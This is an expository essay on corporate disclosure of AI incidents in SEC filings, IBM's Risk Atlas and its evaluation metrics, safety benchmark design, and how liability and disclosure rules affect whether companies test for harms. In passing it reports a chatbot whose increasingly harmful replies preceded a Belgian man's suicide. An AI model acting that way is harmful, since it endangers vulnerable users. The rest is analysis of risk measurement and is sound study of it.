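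As the Gemini case shows, a couple of words are enough for a match. The researchers reviewed 94 of the incidents counted as disclosed both before and after, and in 89 the passage described the kind of harm that occurred. But the main model rated 43 of those descriptions as general. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" matched an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. A stricter test would therefore have put the undisclosed share above half.

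### Technical failures and harm to society

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system made errors, malfunctioned or came under attack. They did so for four of the 169 incidents (2%) involving social system harms, which include damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and mass surveillance, and the concentration of power.

A company that lists many technical risks will match many technical incidents by luck. To account for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year and repeated this 1,000 times. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms in advance. The real figures were 62% and 1%. Companies thus anticipated technical failures only slightly more often than chance would predict, and they disclosed harms to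 society far less often.

The gap also appears within individual companies, so differences between companies can't explain it. Alphabet had disclosed the risk type in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. The figures were 61% and 4% for Meta, and 60% and 0% for Microsoft.

The size of the gap depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used the MIT database's seven broad domains instead of its 24 types, the undisclosed share of social system harms fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as disclosing damage to the information ecosystem. The undisclosed share of system failures stayed at 33%. It is reasonable to separate inaccurate answers from damage to the information ecosystem, since a wrong answer to one person is a different harm from a decline in what everyone can trust. Still,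 the 98% includes harms that companies did not name but for which some had disclosed related risks. Alphabet told investors that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", without specifying the effects.

The filings also contain both framings found in risk taxonomies. For 525 of the 951 incidents whose risk type a company disclosed at some point, at least one matching passage named somebody other than the company as harmed. For 365, the passages named only the company. Most of these involved the safety and limitations of AI systems, where companies typically wrote about their own liability and lost revenue. Technical failures were among the harms companies disclosed most often, but the descriptions frequently left out the people those failures hurt.

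### Why the undisclosed share fell

On average over ten years, half of incidents were of a type that the company never disclosed. That share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The table shows how it changed for three kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Earlier incidents | Later incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Representational harms, such as demeaning portrayals of a social group | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
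| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

The share of representational harms, meaning harms to groups of people or to society, that went undisclosed fell from 120 of 141 incidents to two of 62. This suggests that companies don't write only about their own losses. But the improvement may be shallow. A single sentence in Alphabet's January 2024 filing, which lists harmful content and discrimination among possible problems with its AI, was enough to match many later incidents. Of the 43 general matches in the researchers' sample, 36 involved Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft.

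The number of undisclosed incidents stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter, while the number of disclosed incidents rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026.

Companies seem to have responded more to ChatGPT than to their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases of a company starting to disclose a type of risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company in the previous year. New European laws and a US executive order on AI date from the same period, so the data can't separate their effects from ChatGPT's. But companies added many types of risk at about the same time, which suggests a common cause rather than a separate calculation about each harm.

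### Harms that somebody can make the company pay for

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies tend to include harm to people in their filings once somebody can impose a cost on the company for it. A person who suffers discrimination or a privacy violation can complain, claim compensation or stop using the service. Damage to the information ecosystem is spread across the public, so it rarely gives any individual a claim.

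Fraud fits this account. Of the fraud incidents, 42% were of a type that the company never disclosed to investors. In most of them, somebody misused an AI system at other people's expense, for example by running deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post, so the victims bore most of the cost. Companies that hadn't disclosed fraud before an incident did so afterwards in 25% of cases, compared with 9% for all incidents.

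Other findings fit this explanation less well. Only 63 of the 169 social system harms affected society as a whole, but companies also disclosed almost none of the other 106. The Turkish news outlets were easy to identify, had lost readers and faced a threat to their revenue, so an identifiable victim is evidently not enough to make a company disclose a harm. Perhaps the outlets had no strong legal claim, or any claim would have been too small to matter to Alphabet's investors.

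Company size probably matters in other cases too, because an injury that could ruin a small company may be immaterial to a very large one. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The workers were identifiable and their injuries were obvious, but Amazon's annual reports from before and after the accident didn't mention harm from AI. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for only eight of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72.

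These researchers observed what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost, so they couldn't test their explanation directly. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) come a little closer to testing it. They searched for 307 incidents involving 21 companies in SEC filings from the 12 months after each incident. The companies specifically disclosed only four. For three more, they reported a related lawsuit or official proceeding without clearly identifying the incident.

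Nearly all of the seven disclosed incidents involved money or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving car company. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI. Seven cases are too few to establish a cause, and the three vaguer ones counted only because they involved legal proceedings, so part of the pattern follows from how cases were counted.

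The law may also encourage vague writing. As Allmendinger and colleagues explain, investors generally can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, though the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. A company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million over its statements about the misuse of user data. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a broad warning that doesn't need updating after each incident. For 845 incidents, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after. In 746 of those cases, they either left the relevant passage unchanged or made only an unspecific change.

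### OpenAI and Anthropic

This evidence excludes some of the most important AI companies because they were not publicly traded. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the SEC data except Alphabet, and Anthropic was also among the private companies with the most incidents. The results therefore describe companies such as Alphabet, Tesla and Meta better than the AI industry as a whole. The incident databases also rely largely on press coverage, so the results depend on what journalists report.

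Anthropic filed to sell shares in late October 2026, after the period these researchers studied. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Anthropic warns, for example, that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

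Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic describes such harms only as possible costs to itself. But his own summary shows that financial materiality didn't keep them out. The prospectus covers catastrophic risk, job losses and the concentration of power, including subjects that large listed companies almost never mention. Other omissions are more telling. By his account, Anthropic mentions over-reliance once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling. (Chakravorti runs a register of AI risks and compares the prospectus with it, so he has some interest in finding gaps.)

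### Should filings cover harm that costs a company nothing?

Allmendinger and colleagues use their results to argue for impact materiality. If companies disclose a harm only when it threatens their profits, the public record will keep leaving out people who can't affect those profits. The EU AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because it requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Disclosure can also change behaviour. The researchers cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

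One could reply that the absence of social system harms from SEC filings is not a defect, because the filings exist to protect investors. An investor reading a 10-K wants to know what could reduce the value of the shares, and a long account of harms that won't do so makes the important risks harder to find. On this view, other laws should protect the public. Chincholikar and Chawla similarly point out that filings are "not incident registers" and that an omission doesn't imply that a company broke the law.

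This is a good defence of the 10-K, but it gives no reason to think anyone else is keeping the missing record. Proposals that stay within the SEC's current purpose wouldn't create that record. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, and suggests systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require widespread customer remediation. None of these would cover the traffic lost by the Turkish news outlets.

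Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products do to others. This would leave the prospectus to investors and avoid most of the objection. But the company would still choose what to include, and experience in Europe suggests that this discretion matters. Research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues finds that even under double materiality, companies are less likely to judge harm to affected communities material than harm to workers or consumers. None of the ten topics in the EU standards is specifically about AI.

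Regulators could instead fine companies heavily for harming the public. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices. A fine of that size would be material to investors under the existing disclosure rules. It would give the company a reason to prevent the harm as well as describe it, but only if the law covers the harm and the regulator can prove it.

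Outside pressure preceded some practical changes. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press, not to disclosure. They suggest that companies may monitor a risk more closely once it appears in a filing, but they didn't study this. A 10-K rarely shows whether anyone has tested for the risks it lists. Alphabet's warning about "harmful content", for example, doesn't show whether or how much its staff tested for threatening messages. A company could also test thoroughly for a harm that its lawyers consider immaterial.

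## Which harms have tests, and does testing follow the framing?

IBM's public software documentation lets outsiders trace some atlas entries to a test, which most company filings don't. Most of the risks IBM tests for are ones a computer can detect in a model's reply. IBM's old warnings about fines don't reliably predict which risks it tests for.

### Eight risks with a metric

IBM's *Model risk evaluation engine*, a documentation page from July 2025, describes software that tests language models for eight risks from the atlas. They are toxic output, harmful output, hallucination, output bias, harmful code generation, jailbreaking, prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input) and prompt leaking (getting a model to reveal its developer's instructions). For each risk, the software runs the model on one or more standard datasets and computes a metric.

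The atlas reached 95 entries that month, so the software covers about one in twelve of them. It has no metric for human agency, over-reliance, environmental impact or copyright infringement.

If IBM had chosen these eight risks for legal reasons, most of the metrics should belong to entries that mentioned harm to business in 2024. The eight risks correspond to five entries in the 2024 list, because the three prompt attacks shared one entry then and IBM added the entry for harmful output later.

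| Harm mentioned in the 2024 entry | Entries | Entries with a metric in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Business only | 23 | 2 |
| Both | 12 | 3 |
| People only | 5 | 0 |
| Neither | 9 | 0 |

All five entries with a metric mentioned harm to business, but this is weak support for the framing explanation. Of the 49 entries, 35 mentioned harm to business, so five picked at random would all have mentioned it about one time in six. Entries that mentioned people were no less likely to have a metric (three of 17) than entries that mentioned business (five of 35).

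Most of the business-only entries have no metric either. Copyright infringement has none, even though IBM's white paper cites the *New York Times* lawsuit. If IBM tested mainly for what might get it sued, it would probably have started with copyright infringement.

The tested risks are also ones that a program can check for in a model's reply. It can look for insults, false statements or dangerous code, and it can usually detect whether a prompt attack worked. None of the 13 entries on governance, law and society has a metric, regardless of what IBM wrote about fines.

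This comparison covers only one product, and IBM may use other tools for other risks. It is also unclear whether IBM chose these tests before or after it deleted most of its warnings about fines.

### Following the links in Nexus

Risk Atlas Nexus, IBM's open-source system for moving from risks to remedies, is broader than the evaluation software. Bagehorn and colleagues describe two kinds of remedy in it: detectors, which run alongside an AI system and flag problems such as social bias, and recommended actions for organisations, many of them from NIST. Nexus also includes evaluations, which can be benchmarks, single metrics or sets of questions.

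In an IBM demonstration on 27 November 2025, the system contained 556 risks, 254 actions, 24 evaluations and 17 detectors. The difference in counts exaggerates the gap in testing, because the risks come from 11 overlapping taxonomies and one detector can cover several versions of the same risk.

IBM's entry for toxic output has no detector or action directly attached to it, but it links to similar risks in other taxonomies that do. Those links lead to three Google detectors, for sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment, and to 36 distinct recommended actions (47 counting repeats). Only 12 of the 36 come from NIST's Measure function, and some of the others are very general, such as NIST's advice on sorting risks into tiers.

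The entry on environmental impact has no direct detector or action either, so empty fields alone don't show that a risk is neglected. IBM links the entry to NIST's risk of the same name, where a user could look for advice. Nexus also has fields for the electricity use and carbon emissions of adapters, which are small add-ons that fit a model to a particular task. IBM left these fields blank for both adapters shown in the demonstration. Two records are little evidence, but someone at IBM evidently thought these quantities were worth recording.

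For over-reliance, Nexus offers a tool that checks whether a set of documents contains the answer to a user's question. Suppose a hospital chatbot looks up doses in a drug guide that has no advice on failing kidneys. The tool could stop the chatbot from guessing, which might save the woman in the dosage example from an overdose. But it can't measure whether patients trust the chatbot too much. IBM's *Over- or under-reliance on AI agents* defines over-reliance as accepting an agent's behaviour even when it is probably undesirable. A test of over-reliance would therefore have to measure what people accept as well as what the system does.

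Human agency is even further from having a test. IBM's *AI agents' Impact on human agency risk for AI* defines the risk as an effect on people's ability to make choices and act independently in their own best interests, but it explains why this matters in terms of false and misleading content. A tester who relied on that explanation might reasonably use the hallucination metric, which measures how often the model is wrong. But a chatbot could weaken someone's independence without saying anything false, for example if the person came to ask it about every decision.

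Some links in Nexus appear to be wrong or missing. Google's harassment category is linked to over-reliance, for no obvious reason. The document-checking tool lists hallucination as a related risk, but in IBM's demonstration, a search for tools related to hallucination returned none. A compliance officer running the same search could wrongly conclude that no tool existed. A missing link is therefore weak evidence that IBM considers a harm unimportant.

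Evaluations can cover more than a model's replies. Nexus links three atlas entries on transparency to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how open developers are about their models. In principle, researchers could assess a product's effect on human agency in a similar way, by examining how the company designed it.

### A suicide in the toxicity category

In its 2024 white paper, IBM defines "toxicity" as using a model to generate hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content, and groups it under "misuse" with disinformation and deepfakes. Its example is the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot for six weeks. The February 2025 web version, *Spreading toxicity risk for AI*, has the same example and specifies that the misuse is intentional.

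The case doesn't fit this definition well. The chatbot's replies became increasingly harmful, but IBM doesn't suggest that the man or anyone else was trying to produce hateful content.

The natural test for this category is a toxicity detector, which scores text for abuse, threats and similar content. Nexus links the entry to the Google categories for hate speech and harassment, each of which has its own detector. But a detector for hatred or bullying might not flag a chatbot that tells a despairing man, in warm and polite language, that he is right to give up. If it scored each message separately, it would also miss a conversation that became more dangerous over several weeks.

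By 2025 the atlas had a more suitable entry, IBM's *Harmful output risk for AI*, which covers language that leads to physical harm, including "covertly dangerous" statements. It is also one of the eight risks with a metric, so a customer who runs all the tests has some chance of catching a chatbot that encourages suicide. The chance is lower for a customer who reads about the Belgian man, looks at the category and tests only for toxicity.

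Nexus also contains a category specifically for suicide and self-harm, from the safety benchmark AILuminate. IBM's entry for toxic output lists AILuminate's categories for violent and sex-related crimes as related risks, but not this one. To get from the toxic output entry to the suicide and self-harm category, a user has to go through an intermediate risk, such as one from NIST or the MIT database.

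Liability framing probably isn't why the case is in the wrong category, since the case stayed there even after the 2025 version dropped the 2024 entry's warning about fines. A simpler explanation is that IBM may have defined the category to match tools it was already developing. The white paper mentions filters, then in development, to remove hate speech, biased language and profanity from training data. The case may have seemed close enough to include.

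### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Like IBM's tests, most safety benchmarks target what is easy to detect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 170 (81%) test for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of problems that researchers expect but don't fully understand, and only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

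The remaining five deal with problems that are well documented elsewhere but that safety tests rarely cover. One is that a system can do more harm to vulnerable people than to others. A benchmark might count a chatbot's answer as correct if it gives the usual adult dose of a drug, but that dose could poison the woman with failing kidneys. The test could detect this danger only if the question mentioned her kidney function.

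Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. On such a test, a dose that causes a headache and a dose that kills each count as one failure. Just 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

A pass rate also doesn't show how often a failure will occur in normal use. To illustrate this, Yu and colleagues took the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused requests in four categories from the AIR 2024 taxonomy. They then used WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to estimate how common each kind of request is. Multiplying a category's frequency by the share of its requests that the model doesn't refuse gives a rough rate of exposure. Two of the paper's four results don't match this formula, so the table shows all four recalculated from the paper's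 inputs.

| Category | Share refused | Such requests per 100,000 | Not refused, per 100,000 requests of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

The model refuses most requests in every category, but exposure to sexual content is about 800 times as high as exposure to self-harm content. Setting priorities by exposure alone would put sexual content first and self-harm last, which would be a mistake if one bad reply about suicide can contribute to a death. Yu and colleagues recommend combining likelihood with severity, the two quantities in NIST's definition of risk.

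Even the exposure figures are only proxies for harm. A reply that isn't a refusal may be kind and sensible, especially when somebody mentions self-harm. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm people suffer.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scored 26 benchmarks on how likely they are to mislead their users. All 26 had a significant weakness in at least one of five areas, including comprehensiveness and correctness.

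### Tests that share a label

A company could describe a harm carefully, choose a benchmark whose name matches it and still measure something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) looked for this problem by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety.

Researchers grouped safety benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure, such as bias or refusal, and compared how the benchmarks in each group ranked the models. Benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently, although a model that does well on one bias benchmark should usually do well on another if both measure the same thing. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

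Good bias benchmarks can disagree because bias has many forms. A test about gender in job adverts could reasonably rank models differently from a test about religion. It is harder to excuse the results for BBQ, a well-known benchmark that tests for bias with multiple-choice questions about social groups. Models' rankings on its accuracy score were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A model has to work out which answer the text supports, so a better reasoner may score higher without being any less biased in other situations.

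According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. If the score improves from one model to the next, readers might assume that the company has reduced bias, when the model may simply have become better at reasoning.

These findings weaken the case that a taxonomy's wording shapes what gets measured. If two tests labelled "bias" can measure different things, we can't predict much about what a company will measure from how its taxonomy describes bias. The choice of benchmark may matter more than whether the taxonomy mentions lawsuits or people.

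### Categories named after crimes

AILuminate, the source of the suicide category in Nexus, comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Several AILuminate categories have legal names, including violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation and intellectual property, but others, such as hate and sexual content, don't.

Most of these categories are about harm to people, though their legal names might suggest liability framing. In the version that IBM reproduces, a reply fails the violent crimes category if it would enable, encourage or endorse a crime such as murder or kidnapping, but it can pass if it only describes one. The victim would be a person or, in the case of animal cruelty, an animal, and the main legal risk would usually fall on the user who committed the crime. Defamation and intellectual property are closer to liability framing,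 because the injured party might sue the company whose model produced the text.

A list based on crimes can still leave gaps, because many harms aren't illegal. Examples include trusting a chatbot too much and becoming lonely when a company withdraws it. AILuminate's list makes an important exception to the focus on crimes by including suicide and self-harm.

AIR 2024 shows how a taxonomy can be written with testing in mind. Nexus includes its categories, with definitions worded like instructions to a grader. Spear phishing means sending a fraudulent message tailored to its victim. Under the definition, a model's reply counts if it could facilitate or encourage such a message, which a person or another model can judge from the reply alone. Emotional dependence would be much harder to define this way because it develops in the user over time.

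Companies' wording can also reach a test through AIR 2024, which draws partly on company policies and supplies the categories used in AIR-Bench. For severity, Yu and colleagues list AI usage policies among the sources that benchmark designers used to justify their severity levels. If a company's policy treats a harm as minor, a benchmark based on that policy may do so too. But these policies are mostly rules for customers, so they pass on a concern with misuse more than a fear of lawsuits.

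### What developers publish

Published documents more often show that developers have thought about a risk than that anyone has tested for it. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on the website Hugging Face, and extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk. A model card's warning that a model may be biased is useful to customers, but the developer could have written it without running any tests.

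Companies may also have tests that outsiders never see. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes specialist audit firms that keep both their risk lists and their testing methods secret. It rates IBM's atlas as one of the most operationally serious published frameworks, though IBM has included the Eticas taxonomy in Nexus, so this opinion isn't fully independent. If the rating is right, other companies' public lists may have even weaker links to tests, though their private lists could be better or worse.

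### Ease, inheritance and dangerous capabilities

The simplest alternative to the framing explanation is that people test for what is easy to score. Yu and colleagues describe the prompts in current benchmarks as "optimized for ease of measurement". Desai and colleagues also left out benchmarks that needed human scoring, so that they could automate the work, and those with multi-turn conversations, to save computing power. Over-reliance and a dangerous six-week conversation are hard to study without human scoring or multi-turn tests. Most of these researchers work at universities and have no chatbot they could be sued over, so fear of liability is unlikely to explain their choices.

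Ease doesn't explain everything. A program could search a model's replies for long passages from copyrighted books, and measuring electricity doesn't require any judgement about language. Neither is among the eight risks that IBM's software measures. (IBM would need the protected books for the first, and access to the data centre for the second, which may be reason enough.)

Harms that are difficult to test can still be tested. MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* describes an October 2025 meeting where 80 experts from more than 40 institutions worked on ways to evaluate AI's effect on people. One of their subjects was whether people can think critically and make informed decisions, which is close to IBM's definition of human agency. The hospital study in Sichuan also measured what patients and doctors did after a chatbot gave advice, though it needed thousands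 of appointments.

A second explanation is that companies reuse the tools and datasets they already have. Before generative AI became widespread, IBM had built toolkits to assess fairness, explainability, privacy, uncertainty and resistance to attacks. The newer software has metrics for bias and prompt attacks, which fits this explanation, but its lack of metrics for privacy and explainability does not. Bagehorn and colleagues also point out that people can assess risks with many existing datasets whose main purpose is to check whether a model's answers are correct.

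Nexus links hallucination to TruthfulQA, which illustrates the limits of such reuse. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Some questions are about health, so a hospital might see the benchmark as relevant to its dosage chatbot. But a model can answer these questions correctly and still recommend the wrong dose for someone with failing kidneys.

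The third explanation, that companies focus on dangerous capabilities such as helping to make weapons, doesn't fit IBM's tests. None of the eight metrics is specifically about weapons, and the atlas entry on dangerous use has no metric of its own. In Nexus, IBM links that entry to NIST's risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which has 28 recommended actions. Dangerous capabilities may make up a much larger share of testing at the companies that build the most powerful models, where the potential harm is greater.

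Bagehorn and colleagues attribute the gap between risks and tests to researchers identifying risks faster than they could develop ways to measure them. One aim of their atlas was to find research opportunities for neglected risks, so an entry without a test could be meant to encourage someone to develop one. This explanation would be easier to believe if IBM had marked which entries it was working on.

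### Could anyone separate these explanations from framing?

None of these researchers set out to test the effect of framing, and none compared harms that were equally easy to measure but worded differently. IBM's 2024 list allows a very rough comparison, because toxic output, harmful code, copyright infringement and the exposure of personal information can all appear in a model's reply, where a program could look for them.

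| Risk | Harm mentioned in 2024 | Metric in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | Both | Yes |
| Exposure of personal information | Both | No |
| Harmful code | Business only | Yes |
| Copyright infringement | Business only | No |

For these four risks, the wording doesn't predict which ones have a metric. But four cases are far too few to rule out an effect, and the risks aren't exactly equally hard to measure. All four entries also mention harm to business, so the comparison can't show what happens when an entry mentions only harm to people.

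Framing might also interact with the other explanations. If a manager mainly wants a record that the company checked for a risk, a cheap automatic test is enough, and the manager has little reason to pay for a user study. The same manager might keep looking for a better test if the entry described an injured patient. The wording would then affect when a team stops looking, and counting which risks have a metric would not reveal this.

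An experiment could directly test whether framing affects which tests teams propose. Researchers could give safety teams the same harm, budget and tools, but describe the harm to half of them as a possible lawsuit and to the rest as a possible injury. They could then compare the tests each group proposed, including how many involved following real users. They would need to repeat the exercise with harms that are easy to score and harms that aren't, to separate the effect of framing from the effect of how easy a harm is to score.

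## Does legal exposure make a company measure a harm or avoid measuring it?

The possibility of a lawsuit may affect testing more than the wording of any risk list does. A company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to measure it, but the test results could become evidence against the company. The developer of the dosage chatbot, for instance, could test for wrong doses to prevent overdoses, or avoid the test so that nobody can later prove it knew the chatbot gave wrong doses.

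### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the woman with failing kidneys sued under strict liability, she would have to prove that the chatbot caused her overdose. Under negligence, she would also have to show that the developer was careless, perhaps because it never tested the chatbot on patients like her.

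Basic economic theory predicts that liability encourages testing. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability leads people to learn as much about the risks they create as is best for society, because a company that pays the whole cost of an accident also gets the whole benefit of preventing it.

The prediction for negligence is less clear. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) explain in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* that it depends on whether courts consider only how much care a company took or also whether it tried to learn about the risk. They also cite Kaplow and Shavell's argument that a negligence rule can make companies seek too much information, because a company that meets the legal standard pays no damages.

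These results assume that victims get compensation. Shavell points out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that liability has a weaker effect if victims might not sue or the company couldn't pay them in full. Both problems could easily arise with AI. The 50 patients whom the hospital chatbot falsely reassured couldn't prove that it caused their late treatment, and a small developer might go bankrupt before compensating everyone it harmed.

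### A flaw that costs users $10 million

Suppose a chatbot has a flaw that will cost its users $10 million. A test to find the flaw costs $0.2 million and a fix costs $3 million, and the company can't fix the flaw without testing first. For society, spending $3.2 million to prevent $10 million of harm is worthwhile.

If victims recover only 5% of their losses, the company pays them $0.5 million and saves a net $2.7 million by not testing. Testing and fixing is cheaper only if victims recover more than 32%.

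That figure assumes the company is sure the flaw exists. If the chance is only one in ten, the expected cost of testing is $0.5 million (the test plus a tenth of the cost of the fix), while the expected harm is $1 million. Victims would then have to recover more than 50% of their losses before the company had a financial reason to test. Harms that nobody has looked for are therefore especially likely to stay unmeasured.

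Now suppose victims recover 40% if they can prove the company knew about the flaw and left it in place. The table shows the company's options when the flaw definitely exists.

| Choice | Test and fix | Paid to victims | Total cost to company | Loss left with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $0 | $0.5m | $0.5m | $9.5m |
| Test and fix | $3.2m | $0 | $3.2m | $0 |
| Test but don't fix | $0.2m | $4m | $4.2m | $6m |

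Once the company has tested, it will fix the flaw, because the fix costs $3 million and leaving the flaw in place costs $4 million. But the company can work this out before it tests, and not testing costs it only $0.5 million. The decision to test matters most, because the company faces the $4 million cost only if it tests.

The higher payment also makes testing more expensive. If victims recovered 5% regardless of what the company knew, a company that tested and did nothing would pay $0.7 million, $0.2 million more than one that never tested. A researcher interested in the harm might be able to find $0.2 million in a budget. With the higher payment, a company that tests pays at least $3.2 million, which is $2.7 million more than one that never tests. A listed company may have a further reason not to test, because once it knows about a problem, describing it as hypothetical can mislead investors.

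Courts could change this by treating a failure to test as carelessness. If victims recovered 40% whether or not the company had tested, not testing would cost $4 million, so the company would test and fix the flaw. But a court would have to decide which tests a careful company would have run. That is difficult for harms such as over-reliance, which few companies know how to test for.

Uncertainty about what courts expect can also encourage the wrong kind of measurement. A doctor who fears a mistaken finding of negligence may order an unnecessary test because it will be easy to prove later that she ordered it. A chatbot developer may be drawn to counting disclaimers for the same reason.

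The example leaves out customers who would switch to a safer product and employees who care about users, and both would make testing more attractive. Successful lawsuits over chatbots could also raise the recovery rate.

### When a company has to publish what it finds

A duty to publish test results can also discourage testing. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains a result from Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) with the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

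Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, asked whether requiring firms to disclose product risks is good for society. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does to buyers. Mandatory disclosure requires the firm to publish whatever it learns, while voluntary disclosure lets it publish good results and withhold bad ones. They begin with firms that aren't liable for the harm.

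Buyers in the model are suspicious of firms that publish nothing, but they can't tell which of those firms never tested and which are hiding a bad result. A firm hiding a bad result therefore faces less suspicion than it would if buyers knew it had tested.

This example, adapted from one in the paper's appendix, illustrates the effect. Nine in ten potential buyers value a product at $5, and the rest value it at $7. The product costs nothing to make. There is an 80% chance that it does $4 of harm to each user and a 20% chance that it does $6. The table shows the firm's profit per potential buyer before the cost of the test. The last column assumes that half of all firms test.

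| | Must publish results | May stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $0.60 | $0.33 |
| Test finds $4 of harm | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Test finds $6 of harm | $0.10 | $0.33 |
| Average profit with a test | $0.82 | $0.87 |
| Value of the test to the firm | $0.22 | $0.53 |

When firms must publish test results, buyers expect an untested product to cause the average harm of $4.40, so the firm can charge everyone $0.60. When firms may stay silent, buyers expect about $4.67 of harm from a silent firm because it might be hiding a bad result, and the price falls to $0.33. Testing is worth more in the second case because the firm can dispel that suspicion by publishing a good result and loses nothing by hiding a bad one. A firm would pay $0.40 per potential buyer for the test only if it could stay silent about the result.

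More testing doesn't necessarily make the public better off, since buyers of the more harmful product never see the result. Polinsky and Shavell show that either disclosure rule can be better for society. The same is true under negligence, because firms in their model take the required care and so never have to pay. Under strict liability, the choice of rule makes no difference because buyers know they will receive full compensation and don't need the information, but people harmed by a chatbot can't count on full compensation.

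The model also assumes that the people harmed are the firm's customers, but the subject of a deepfake usually isn't a customer of the company whose software made it. Bad test results might not reduce sales, so the company would have little commercial reason to test under either rule.

### Why many companies don't measure racial bias

Some companies seem to avoid measuring harm for legal reasons. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations, most of them technology companies, about using demographic data to look for bias. A company can't tell whether its speech recognition works less well for Black users unless it knows, or estimates, which users are Black. Almost everyone interviewed described access to such data as a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had gender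 and age, but few had race unless they worked in employment, healthcare or sometimes finance.

Where discrimination law was unclear, participants feared that finding bias without a clear plan to reduce it would expose the company to lawsuits. This is much like the known but unfixed flaw in the $10 million example. One manager described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing against the risk that the data would leak or be "scooped up in some sort of litigation". Participants also said it was often easier to avoid drawing attention to possible discrimination by not collecting the data.

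Companies in more regulated fields did more testing. Participants who worked on hiring tools often had data on gender and race from a standard US government form. They used it to check their models against the "80% rule", a rule of thumb from the US employment regulator. Under this rule, there may be a problem if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's.

Participants said US law requires mortgage lenders to collect demographic data but almost forbids collecting it for other credit products. Regulators expect lenders not to discriminate on either kind of product. Where data is missing, lenders estimate applicants' race, partly from surnames. A separate compliance team then tests finished models and sends back any that discriminate. One participant thought lenders kept engineers away from these tests partly to stop them from gaming the results. This separation can also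 leave engineers unaware of how their models affect different groups.

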